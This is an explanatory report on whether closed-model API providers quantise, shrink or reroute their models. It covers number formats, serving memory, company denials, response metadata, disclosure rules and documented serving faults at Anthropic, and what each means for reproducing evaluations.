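# Whether language models behind commercial APIs are quantised or reduced, and what that means for reproducing evaluations of closed models

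## How a language model is stored, shrunk and served through an API

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models and sell access to them through an application programming interface (API). A customer's software sends text to a web address, servers run the model on it, and text comes back. The customer pays by the amount of text and never holds a copy of the model. Researchers who test the models' abilities or safety mostly use the same API and see no more than any other customer.

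The company behind the API decides how to run the model, and some ways are much cheaper than others. It can store the model's numbers with fewer bits (quantisation), serve a smaller model under the same name, or use less computation for each reply. Any of these can change the replies and therefore the model's test scores. Outsiders can check for such changes in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, but they have much less evidence for closed models, whose weights stay with the developer. As a result, nobody outside the company can identify exactly which system produced a closed model's published score.

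### Weights, tokens and probabilities

A language model consists mostly of weights, usually many billions of numbers adjusted during training. It processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes models whose list has about 128,000 entries.

To continue a text, the server turns its tokens into numbers, multiplies them by the weights in layer after layer, and ends with one score *z* for every token on the list. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

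p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

T is the temperature, and higher values make the choice more random. The server draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Some APIs also return the logarithm of the probability of each chosen token. Testers can use these log probabilities to detect small changes in a model that don't change the text.

Small changes in the scores can still alter the text. Suppose two candidate tokens have scores of 2.00 and 1.95, and all others are negligible. At T = 1, the first token has a probability of 51.2%. If rounding inside the model shifts the scores to 1.97 and 1.99, that probability falls to 49.5%. A server that always picks the most likely token will then pick the second token instead, and the rest of the text may differ too.

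### Number formats and rounding

Developers long released models with 16 bits per weight, in either FP16 or BF16. These two formats divide the bits differently between range and precision. Eight-bit formats (FP8, INT8) halve the storage space, and four-bit formats (FP4, INT4) halve it again. "FP" stands for floating point, where the gaps between representable values grow with the size of the values, and "INT" stands for integer, where the gaps are equal.

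Integer rounding moves each weight to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. With a step of 0.1, the weights 0.70, 0.12, −0.33 and 0.04 become 0.7, 0.1, −0.3 and 0.0. The computer needs to store only the whole numbers 7, 1, −3 and 0, which fit in four bits each, and one copy of the step. If the layer multiplies each weight by an input of 1 and adds the results, it now gets 0.50 instead of 0.53. Errors like this occur throughout the model, partly cancel, and slightly change the token scores.

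The size of the step largely determines how much precision is lost. Four signed bits cover the whole numbers from −8 to 7. If the group also contained a weight of 7.0, the step would have to grow to 1.0, and the original four weights would become 1, 0, 0 and 0, keeping almost nothing of their original values. Practical formats therefore give each small block of weights its own step, or scale, so that an outlier reduces precision only within its block.

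FP4 has the same weakness. *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares it to a ruler with fifteen marks: 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6. A scale determines where the ruler lies on the real numbers. Two versions are in wide use, and *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026) defines both. MXFP4, an open industry standard, attaches one 8-bit scale to every 32 values, which must be a power of two. NVFP4, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, attaches a finer 8-bit scale to every 16 values and adds one more scale for the whole table of weights. Including the scales, MXFP4 takes 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits per value and NVFP4 takes about 4 + 8/16 = 4.5.

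### What fewer bits save

The weights of a 70-billion-weight model take 140 GB of memory at 16 bits (two bytes) each, 70 GB at 8 bits and 35 GB at 4 bits. Harvard Edge's *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* (2026) gives the same 140 and 35 GB for Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and points out that 140 GB does not fit on an H100, an NVIDIA processor with 80 GB of memory. NVIDIA lists minimum requirements close to these figures, 138 GB at 16 bits and 69 GB at FP8, an 8-bit format.

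Besides the weights, the server has to store intermediate results for every conversation in progress, in what is called the key-value cache. In Llama 3 70B, this cache takes about 0.33 MB per token at 16 bits, or 1.3 GB for a conversation of 4,096 tokens. The table below applies these figures to two H100s with 160 GB of memory in total, ignoring the memory that the serving software needs.

| Format of the weights | Bytes per weight | Size of 70 billion weights | Memory left over | Conversations of 4,096 tokens at once |
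|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (BF16, FP16) | 2 | 140 GB | 20 GB | about 15 |
| 8-bit (FP8, INT8) | 1 | 70 GB | 90 GB | about 67 |
| 4-bit (FP4, INT4), without scales | 0.5 | 35 GB | 125 GB | about 93 |

The same hardware serves four to six times as many customers. A rule of thumb from the computer maker Lenovo estimates the memory a model needs by adding 20% to the size of its weights for other data. By that rule, the 8-bit version needs 84 GB, slightly too much for a single H100, while the 4-bit version needs 42 GB and fits.

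Using fewer bits also saves time, because a processor has to fetch weights from memory repeatedly as it produces tokens. Huang and colleagues count this traffic among the main bottlenecks. When both the weights and the intermediate values (activations) are in four bits, the multiplications can run up to four times as fast as at 16 bits on NVIDIA's newest chips. Developers report smaller speedups for whole models, between one and a half and two times.

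### Four different things that people call "a reduced model"

When people complain that a provider has "quantised" or "nerfed" a model, they conflate several practices that have little in common technically. Each saves money in a different way and leaves different traces.

**Quantising a finished model** means rounding its weights to a lower precision after the developer has trained and released it. A typical example is NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 70B Instruct FP8*. NVIDIA took Meta's finished 16-bit model, ran a set of news articles through it to choose suitable scales, and converted the weights and activations of its main multiplications to FP8. Memory use fell by about half, and speed on an H100 rose by half. NVIDIA did no further training, so the model did not adapt to the rounding. The loss in quality is often small (a later section covers the experiments), but it is a loss relative to the 16-bit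 original, which anyone can download.

**Training the model for low precision.** Since 2025 several developers have made rounding part of training, a technique called quantisation-aware training. *DeepSeek-V4* explains how it works. The training software stores a master copy of each weight at 32 bits. At every step it rounds a copy of these weights to FP4, computes the model's output with the rounded values, and applies the resulting correction to the 32-bit master. Over many steps the master weights move to values that still work well after rounding. DeepSeek also uses the FP4 weights when it generates text during reinforcement learning, so that the model behaves in training as it will in service.

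The low-precision version of such a model is the original. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K2 Thinking in this form in 2025, with INT4 weights. Its *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* reports text generation at roughly twice the speed and states that the company ran all its benchmarks in INT4, so the published scores were measured at the same precision as the published weights. Artificial Analysis (2025), a benchmarking firm, put the download at about 594 GB, against just over 1 TB for the earlier Kimi K2 Instruct, which has the same number of weights in FP8. Moonshot AI had not released a larger file of the new model before this one. For the model's successor, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports MXFP4 weights with 8-bit activations, and says the model was trained for them from the first stage of fine-tuning onwards.

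DeepSeek and Moonshot both introduced the rounding after pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from raw text. NVIDIA has published a method for doing the pretraining itself in NVFP4.

"A 4-bit model" is a loose description, because some of the model's weights may be stored at higher precision. All these models are mixtures of experts. Many of their layers contain hundreds of sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The experts hold most of the weights. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) finds that gpt-oss-120b (an open-weight model from OpenAI), Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek's 4-bit model all store the experts in four bits and most of the rest at higher precision. Accounts also differ on which 4-bit format a model uses. Huang and colleagues write that DeepSeek-V4 uses NVFP4, while DeepSeek's own report gives MXFP4. DeepSeek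 is the better authority on its own model, but the discrepancy shows that the format can be misreported even when the weights are public.

**Serving a smaller model.** A model with fewer parameters needs less memory and less arithmetic per token at any precision. Developers usually sell several sizes under related names. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. If a paper reports a result only for "DeepSeek-V4", readers can't tell which of these models was tested, even though one is more than five times the size of the other.

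Many smaller models come from distillation, in which a "student" model trains to match the token probabilities of a "teacher". OpenAI, for instance, describes its GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini voice model in OpenAI's *Changelog* as a faster, cheaper distilled model. The student is a new model with its own weights, and it can differ from the teacher in ways that no rounding would produce. Distillation does not always shrink anything, though. DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialists, in mathematics, coding and other fields, and then distilled them all into one general model by minimising

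L = Σ w(i) · KL(student ‖ teacher i)

where KL measures how far the student's probabilities lie from the teacher's, and w(i) is the importance of each specialist. The word "distilled" in a model's description is therefore no proof that the model is small.

A provider can keep a model's weights and change other parts of the service, and reasoning effort is the clearest case. Current models write out intermediate thinking before they answer, and a setting controls how much. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's documentation of a model from September 2026, lists five levels from "low" to "max" and a price of $50 per million output tokens. At that price, a reply of 20,000 tokens, including thinking, costs $1, and one of 2,000 tokens costs $0.10. API customers get part of the saving from a shorter reply. A company that sells a flat monthly subscription keeps all of it, so it has a stronger reason to reduce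 thinking for subscribers.

Hidden instructions, which a provider may place ahead of the user's text, require computation with every request, so shorter ones use less. A filter that blocks a request early avoids running the large model, although companies install filters mainly for safety. Routing sends some requests to a different model, so a score can reflect the answers of two models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* describes a setting that lets customers retry a request on another Claude model after a safety filter has refused it. When Moonshot compared Kimi K3 with its rivals, it labelled the Fable 5 column "with fallback", because on at least one benchmark the requests that Fable 5 refused went to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

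The output a user receives depends on the model's weights, precision, serving software, sampling settings, hidden prompts, filters, routing and reasoning effort. In the rest of this report, "served configuration" means all of these together.

### Names, hosts and reference weights

A customer reaches the model through an endpoint, which is the API's web address plus a model name. The name may be a snapshot, which is meant to stay with one version of the model, or an alias, which the provider can point to a new version at any time. OpenAI moved its alias `chat-latest` to a new model on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, so a researcher who used that name all autumn will have tested at least three models. The name `gpt-5.6` points to `gpt-5.6-sol`, the largest of three sizes.

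Snapshots used to be recognisable by a date, as in `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, but some now have none. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for that model's newest dated snapshot, whereas `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a fixed snapshot. OpenAI's list of snapshots and aliases for GPT-6 Astra contains only the undated `gpt-6-astra`.

Even a fixed model name does not fix the whole served configuration. Anthropic promises constant weights for each name but reserves the right to change the request router, safety filters and sampling logic, and it warns that such updates occasionally alter behaviour slightly. Snapshots also expire, and OpenAI will shut down `gpt-5-2025-08-07` and `o3-2025-04-16` on 11 December 2026, after six months' notice. From that day, nobody will be able to repeat an evaluation of either model through the standard API.

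The company that serves a model through an API may not be its developer. A first-party host serves its own models, as Anthropic does on the Claude API, while a third-party host serves another company's. Third-party hosts serve closed models by agreement with the developer. Amazon and Google, for example, offer Anthropic's models on their clouds, and *Available models*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, lists one service with exactly the same model names as Anthropic's own. In 2025 Anthropic stated that snapshots with the same date were identical on every platform, which customers have to take on trust. Any company with enough processors can download an open-weight model and sell access to it without such an agreement, at whatever precision it likes.

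The open-weight host is nevertheless the easier one to check, because a tester can download the same files. Run at the precision in which the developer released them, they serve as reference weights, the standard for judging a host's output. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, put the test in formal terms. Let P_spec(y|x) be the probability that the advertised model gives reply y to prompt x, and P_actual(y|x) the probability at the host's endpoint. An honest host satisfies

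P_actual(y|x) = P_spec(y|x) for every prompt x in the test.

An API's output distribution can differ from that of the reference weights because the host serves a smaller model of the same family, a quantised copy, a model from another family or a fine-tuned variant. A host has a clear motive for the first two, which cut its costs while the price stays the same. Whatever the cause, the auditor needs samples from both the API and the reference weights to detect a difference.

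Whether a served model has been reduced depends on the precision at which its developer released it. Meta released Llama 3.1 70B at 16 bits, so an FP8 copy is a reduced version. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in MXFP4, a 4-bit format, so a host that runs it in MXFP4 is serving the original. *Kimi K3 W4AFP8*, a third-party conversion, is also 4-bit but differs from Moonshot's release. It converts the expert weights to INT4, with one scale for every 128 values instead of every 32, and reports scores within two standard errors of Moonshot's on four benchmarks.

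### Three questions about a closed model

Whether commercial providers quantise or reduce their closed models is really three questions:

- Does the API run the model at a lower precision than the developer used for its own published tests?
- Is the model smaller than its name implies?
- Has either of these changed since somebody published a score?

Outsiders normally don't know the precision at which a closed model was tested or the precision at which it is served, so they can't compare the two. Moonshot disclosed the precision it used to test Kimi K2 Thinking, and anyone can confirm the format from the weights. Without such a disclosure, even proof that a closed model runs in four bits would not show that customers get a different model from the one tested, because the developer may have trained it to run in four bits and tested it that way.

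The size of a closed model is also hard to verify. Names such as "GPT-6 Astra" and "Claude Fable 5" do not give a number of parameters, so there is no claim about size to refute unless the developer has made one. Outsiders can estimate size from prices and response speeds, but only by making assumptions about hardware and profit margins that they cannot check either.

A tester can check whether an endpoint has changed over time without access to the weights, because the endpoint's earlier replies serve as the reference. The tester sends a set of prompts, keeps the replies, sends the same prompts a month later and checks whether both sets of replies could have come from the same distribution. In the notation of Cai and colleagues, this compares P_actual at two dates and does not use P_spec.

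The method can detect only changes made after the first reply was saved. A tester who starts after a score was published needs the original outputs, or at least the score itself, to learn anything about the time in between. Providers also decide what data testers can compare. GPT-6 Astra, for example, returns no log probabilities and does not accept a custom temperature, so testers can compare only its text.

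Detecting a change also does not identify its cause. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in how the service encoded images for both models and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. A tester who sent the same images before and after the fix might well have seen different scores even though the model's name had not changed. It would have been hard to tell from the replies alone whether OpenAI had fixed a fault, changed the model's precision or replaced its weights.

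## What developers and hosts disclose about how they serve models

Outsiders can rarely tell from a model's replies alone why its behaviour changed, so they depend on what the companies disclose. Anthropic and OpenAI have both denied reducing their models to save computing power. These denials are somewhat credible because both companies have customers who run their own tests and would leave if they caught a lie. But the denials are narrower than they first appear, and none gives the precision at which a closed model runs.

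### Denials and their exact scope

In early September 2025, after server faults had degraded some of Claude's replies for weeks, Anthropic responded to accusations that it was cutting costs. Simon Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, quotes the company's assurance that it never intentionally degrades quality "as a result of demand or other factors". Later that month, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* stated that the company never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". This second statement omits "intentionally" but lists only three causes, not including cost. Both statements are about reductions from an earlier level, so both would be true of a model that had run at 8 bits since launch.

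The postmortem is also unusually specific about number formats. Claude runs on three kinds of processor (Amazon's Trainium, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs), and Anthropic computes next-token probabilities in BF16, a 16-bit format. After the faults, it moved some other operations to 32 bits. These details cover only the last step of the calculation, so they don't show that Claude runs at 16 bits. The weights in earlier layers could be in any format. Anthropic aims for the same quality on all three platforms, which is a looser standard than identical numerical results. It also warned that its corrected sampling code might treat borderline tokens slightly differently, and that a few customers might want to adjust their settings.

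Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, contains the broadest denial: "We never intentionally degrade our models." How much this rules out depends on what "degrade" and "models" mean. In March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its programming tool, from high to medium, after its tests showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits. It told users about the change in the product and reversed it in April after complaints. The API was unaffected. Anthropic evidently doesn't regard such a trade-off as degrading the model. By the same reasoning, a company could quantise a model, judge the loss negligible and still make this statement in good faith.

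OpenAI's best-known denial of quantisation came after it cut the price of its reasoning model o3 by 80% in June 2025, from $10 to $2 per million input tokens and from $40 to $8 per million output tokens. Willison reports that Adam Groth of OpenAI credited the engineers who had optimised inference, the running of the finished model. OpenAI's changelog entry mentions only the lower price. Willison also preserved a comment on the cheaper o3 by Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI: "Not quantized. Weights are the same." Sanders added that OpenAI would release a changed model under a new name, except for `chatgpt-4o-latest`.

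This goes further than anything Anthropic has said. Taken literally, "not quantized" rules out the possibility that o3 had run at 8 bits since launch. But Sanders was explaining a price cut, and may have meant only that OpenAI had not quantised o3 to make it cheaper. In that case, o3 could have run at 8 bits from the start. A later section covers an independent retest of o3, which can provide evidence about whether the model changed but not about its original precision.

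OpenAI gave a similar assurance in February 2026, this time in its official changelog. After making GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex about 40% faster for API customers, it wrote, "Model and model weights are unchanged." In the Hacker News thread *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex are now 40% faster*, one user suspected that OpenAI had achieved this by lowering the reasoning effort. Sanders replied that each token now took less time, that weights and quality were the same, and that customers could easily detect a reduction by running evaluations against the API. Another user objected that the original complaint had been about ChatGPT, while Sanders was talking about the API.

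That objection is fair, because apps and APIs can differ in prompts and reasoning effort even when the weights are the same. Cheating would be easy to catch if it involved a large reduction, but customers could overlook a small loss from rounding. Anthropic has full access to its models and still overlooked a fault for weeks. It admitted in its postmortem that its own evaluations had missed the degradation users were reporting.

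OpenAI has since cut prices again without repeating its assurance about GPT-5.2. On 30 July 2026 it cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and that of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%. In August it cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol by 20% for input and 33% for output. OpenAI didn't say in its entries for these cuts whether the served configuration had changed. The omission isn't evidence of quantisation, since competition and better software also lower prices, but the statement about GPT-5.2 doesn't establish how GPT-5.6 is served.

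Less information is available about Google. In *How can we verify that the Trial and Paid Versions of Gemini*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user passed on suspicions that Google had replaced the original models with quantised ones, and asked for official clarification. The post shows that customers want an answer, but it is not evidence that the suspicion is correct.

The table below shows how the statements from Anthropic and OpenAI apply to two cases that matter for evaluations. It includes Anthropic's promise about fixed model names, which the next part discusses.

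| Statement | Model has run at 8 bits since launch | Company converts the weights to 8 bits after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2025: no reduction because of demand, time of day or load | Compatible | Compatible if the reason is cost |
| Anthropic, April 2026: no intentional degradation | Compatible | Compatible if Anthropic considers the loss negligible |
| Anthropic, documentation: weights stay fixed for each model name | Compatible | Excluded on an ordinary reading |
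| OpenAI, June 2025: cheaper o3 "not quantized", same weights | Depends on the reading | Excluded for that price cut |
| OpenAI, February 2026: weights of the faster GPT-5.2 unchanged | Compatible | Excluded for that speed-up |

### What fixed names and fast modes promise

A promise attached to a model name is more useful to researchers than a denial after a controversy, because it applies before anything goes wrong. Anthropic promises that a model's weights and "configuration" stay constant, but doesn't specify whether "configuration" includes precision. Converting the weights to 8 bits would break the promise, because it would change the stored numbers. Rounding the activations or the key-value cache more coarsely wouldn't change the weights, and Anthropic could class it as a change to the serving infrastructure, which the promise doesn't cover.

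OpenAI makes a slightly different promise on its GPT-6 Astra page, where it says snapshots let customers "lock in a specific version" so that performance and behaviour remain consistent. Promising consistent behaviour is in one way stronger than promising unchanged weights, because it would cover any change that customers could notice. It is also vaguer, since OpenAI doesn't define how much variation still counts as consistent.

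Both companies now sell faster versions of the same models, which raises the question of precision again. In *Fast mode*, Anthropic offers Claude Opus 5.5 at up to 2.5 times the usual output speed. It describes this as the same model "with a faster inference configuration" and promises that intelligence and capabilities are unchanged. In May 2026 the page also included the line "Same model weights and behavior", which was gone by November. The removal is weak evidence that the weights differ, because companies edit their documentation for many reasons and Anthropic still calls it the same model. But researchers who use fast mode can no longer cite an explicit promise of identical weights.

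OpenAI's *Fast mode* covers speed, price and usage limits, but does not mention weights or precision. It offers GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 2.5 times the standard speed for twice the price. In August 2026, OpenAI also announced an Ultrafast mode for the model, at up to 14 times the standard speed. Some of this speedup could be achieved without changing the precision. For instance, a server can produce each reply faster if it handles fewer requests at once, and the higher price would pay for the idle capacity. Lower precision would also make the model faster. Customers cannot tell from the documentation which method OpenAI uses.

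### What the response itself reveals

API responses contain some information about how the server handled the request. One example is the system fingerprint, a short code that OpenAI introduced in 2023. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) explains that the code identifies the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other configuration. The code changes when the customer alters the request parameters or when OpenAI updates the "numerical configuration" of its infrastructure, which may happen a few times a year.

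The reference to numerical updates means that OpenAI, at least in 2023, expected to change how its servers did arithmetic without renaming the model. This is compatible with Sanders's later promise never to change models silently, if "the model" means only the weights. OpenAI did not specify what a numerical update involved, so it could have been a new number format or merely a different order of additions.

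The fingerprint was also a poor guide to whether outputs would repeat. In OpenAI's demonstration, five requests with the same seed (a number that fixes the random choices), a temperature of 0 and identical fingerprints produced four different texts. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, also warns customers that the seed does not guarantee identical results. The same model name could also return different fingerprints. *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, describes four requests to `gpt-3.5-turbo`, three of which returned one fingerprint and the fourth another. At least two backend configurations were apparently serving the model at the same time. A tester who saw a new fingerprint therefore couldn't tell whether OpenAI had updated the model's servers or sent the request to a different group of them.

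A system fingerprint is a code that changes with any change to model parameters, server settings or infrastructure, according to Glama's *System Fingerprint*, a third-party description. OpenAI's guide to the feature covered two models from 2023, and OpenAI has since archived it. xAI's Grok API seems to have a similar field. The code can alert a tester to a change, but the tester can't work out the number format from it.

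Other response fields are narrower and more dependable. OpenAI returns the service tier that processed each request, and Anthropic returns the speed. These can differ from what the customer requested. OpenAI may move fast requests to standard speed if a customer who sends at least a million tokens per minute increases traffic by more than 50% within 15 minutes, which a large evaluation run could well do. The response then shows the tier as "default", so a researcher who saves the complete responses can later separate the requests served at standard speed from the fast ones.

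The model field can also show that a request was rerouted. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a subscriber to OpenAI's programming tool posted a log in which this field named a dated GPT-5.2 snapshot. The field reveals a switch only if the server reports the model it actually used, so customers can't use it to detect a host that substitutes a model and returns the name they asked for.

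### Why a developer might keep precision secret

Developers have legitimate reasons for saying so little. Precision, together with price and speed, helps competitors estimate a model's size, its hardware needs and the developer's profit. The techniques that preserve quality at low precision are also valuable, and a company that spent months on them gains nothing by announcing that they work. A public commitment to a particular precision would also restrict engineers. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of processor with different native formats, so a label such as "8-bit" might not be accurate for all of them, and each change of hardware could require a new announcement.

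Another argument against disclosure is security, since details of the serving system can help attackers who try to reconstruct parts of a model from its outputs or look for weaknesses in particular hardware and software. Anthropic says in its postmortem that it doesn't usually share this much technical detail about its infrastructure.

These reasons are stronger for a full description of the serving system than for the fact evaluators need most, which is whether the developer serves a model at the same precision it used for the published benchmarks. A developer could state that the two match without naming the format, which would reveal almost nothing to competitors about size or cost. It could also give an auditor the format in confidence. Moonshot disclosed its test precision for Kimi K2 Thinking, but the published weights revealed the format anyway, so this is only a partial precedent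 for closed models.

### Labels and tiers at hosts of open-weight models

Hosts of open-weight models disclosed little for a time, even though they have less to keep secret because the weights are public and customers can compare several hosts of the same model. When Stanford University researchers audited nine hosts in the summer of 2024, only two disclosed changes that alter outputs.

In July 2024, Together AI, a host of open-weight models, began selling Llama 3 in three tiers: "Reference" at 16 bits, "Turbo" at FP8 and "Lite" at INT4. This lets customers choose between price and fidelity and gives researchers a full-precision endpoint to cite. OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards requests to many hosts, labels their endpoints by precision. Customers can restrict their requests to certain formats, such as BF16. Otherwise, OpenRouter may send requests for one model to hosts that run it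 at different precisions, so a single evaluation can mix precisions.

The labels are a clear improvement on what closed developers disclose, but the hosts supply them, and "unknown" is a permitted value. "FP8" may describe only the weights or the activations as well, and it doesn't specify how the host chose the scales. A 4-bit label doesn't prove that the host has reduced the model, since some developers, such as Moonshot, release their models in four bits. Customers can test the endpoint against the reference weights, so a host that gives a false label runs some risk of being caught.

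### Rules and indexes

No major law requires developers to publish the precision at which they serve a model. The European Union's AI Act comes closest, requiring developers of general-purpose models to document them. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, includes a standard documentation form. The form has entries for a model's architecture and total number of parameters, but no separate entry for serving precision. Developers keep it available for the EU's AI Office and national authorities and share some of the information with companies that build products on the model, but the form is not meant for the public. Regulators could therefore use it to learn whether a closed model is smaller than outsiders assume, but evaluators could not.

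American state laws focus on catastrophic risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. It also requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report includes details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. The law doesn't specify whether a quantised copy counts as substantially modified, and a developer that considers the loss in quality negligible would presumably say it doesn't. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also focuses on safety frameworks and incident reports.

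The Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which university researchers score developers on what they disclose, includes quantisation among the 100 indicators in its 2025 edition. The index has no legal force, however, and a developer that keeps its models' precision secret loses only one point.

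## Recorded cases in which a named model was served differently

Companies' promises allow many unannounced changes under the same model name, so public incidents are a better guide to what actually changes. Six cases from August 2025 to September 2026 involve Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. None is a confirmed case of a developer quantising a closed model after release. Where the cause is known, it was a fault in the serving software, a change to an app, a safety measure or the retirement of an older model.

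### Three faults in Claude's servers, August and September 2025

The best-documented case began on 5 August 2025, when Anthropic started misrouting some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for an upcoming version that would accept a million tokens of input. At first the error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across machines, sent many more short requests to those servers. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

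Anthropic reported in its postmortem that about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Some were affected much more than others because the routing was "sticky", meaning follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first. Misrouting was much rarer on other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's and staying below 0.0004% on Google's. Two researchers testing the same snapshot in the same week could therefore have faced very different risks of misrouting, depending on where they bought access.

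Anthropic didn't explain why the long-context servers gave worse answers to short requests. Such servers have to store a much larger key-value cache, so a company might well configure them differently, but nothing in the postmortem indicates that they ran at a different precision.

The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on the Claude API's TPU servers. These servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some replies to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

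A third fault, also on TPUs, followed new code for choosing tokens, which Anthropic deployed on 25 or 26 August (the postmortem contains both dates). The fault affected Haiku 3.5. Anthropic thought it might also have affected Opus 3 and Sonnet 4, but couldn't reproduce it on Sonnet 4. Anthropic removed the code from Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and from Opus 3 on 12 September, and later from Sonnet 4 as a precaution. Neither TPU fault affected customers on Amazon's or Google's platforms, and Anthropic didn't say what share of traffic either fault affected.

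All three faults affected the API, so they could have distorted evaluations as well as ordinary use. Anyone with Claude scores from those weeks may want to check when and on which platform they were run.

### How a precision mismatch led to lost tokens

The third fault arose from an earlier problem with numerical precision. After Claude computes a probability for every token, the server uses top-p sampling to discard the unlikely ones before it picks one. It ranks the tokens and keeps the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. The ranking is complicated because each model is spread over tens of chips or more, which have to exchange data to sort the list.

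In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that its TPU servers occasionally dropped the most probable token at a temperature of zero, when they should always pick it. The model computed its probabilities in BF16, a 16-bit format, but the part of the chip that processed them worked natively in 32 bits. To speed up processing, the compiler, which translates the model's code into chip instructions, converted some operations to 32 bits and left others at 16. As a result, two operations that should have agreed on the most probable token used slightly different numbers.

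As an illustration, suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.4012. The nearest value BF16 can represent is about 0.4004. If one operation finds the maximum in 32 bits, it gets 0.4012. If the next operation keeps only tokens that reach this maximum but reads their probabilities in BF16, it discards the most likely token because of a rounding difference of about 0.0008.

Anthropic's engineers first added a workaround for temperature zero. In August 2025 they rewrote the sampling code to remove the mismatch, and took out the workaround because they believed it was no longer necessary. But the workaround had been hiding a different fault in approximate top-k, the method the servers used to find the most probable tokens quickly. This method may make mistakes among the least likely candidates, where they hardly matter. For certain models and batch sizes (the number of requests that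 a server processes together), however, it sometimes returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token.

The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, depending on which operations ran before and after the faulty operation, and even on whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools. Batch sizes usually depend on how many other customers are sending requests, so an evaluator could presumably have got different results at a busy hour with the same prompts and settings.

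Anthropic switched to an exact method, which had become faster than it once was. The weights stayed the same throughout. The original mismatch arose when the compiler ran some operations at higher precision than the engineers had planned for, so low precision itself was not to blame. An endpoint can therefore have a precision problem even if nobody has quantised the model.

### Why Anthropic's evaluations missed all three

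Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, and releases them to a small group first. It gave several reasons why these safeguards had failed. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final answer can be correct despite a bad token, and many benchmarks score only the final answer. Anthropic also wasn't continuously testing quality on its production servers, where the misrouting took place. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. It had also relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

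Sampling noise can hide a fault that affects few requests. On a benchmark of 500 questions where the model's true score is 80%, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests hits about four questions, so even if it turned four correct answers into wrong ones, the score would drop by only 0.8 points.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback until late in the month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the company didn't immediately connect the increase with that day's load-balancing change.

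### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Anthropic traced the next wave of complaints to a different source, three changes in the software around the model. It found that the API and the servers running the models had worked normally. The changes affected Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK (a toolkit for building agents) and the Claude Cowork app. Researchers who tested Claude as an agent through Claude Code or the SDK were therefore exposed to changes that didn't affect prompts sent directly to the API, although they may have recorded the same model name.

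The first change lowered the default reasoning effort for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 from 4 March to 7 April. Claude Code sends the user's effort setting to the API with each request, and users could raise it at any time. Most kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible.

The second was a bug. Claude Code normally keeps Claude's earlier thinking in the conversation, so that the model has a record of why it took each step. On 26 March Anthropic introduced a rule to delete old thinking a single time when a session resumed after more than an hour idle. By then the server would have dropped its stored copy of the conversation and would have to process everything again, so a shorter conversation would be cheaper to resume. The bug repeated the deletion on every later turn. Claude kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had done things, and users found it forgetful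 and repetitive.

The constant deletions also prevented the server from reusing stored text. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that usage limits were running out too fast. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company, and engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause. They fixed the bug on 10 April.

The third change, on 16 April, added a line to Claude Code's system prompt, the hidden instructions given to the model, telling it to write at most 25 words between tool calls and normally at most 100 in a final reply. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, removing one line of the prompt at a time. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, about as large as the drop some people fear from quantisation. Anthropic withdrew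 the instruction on 20 April.

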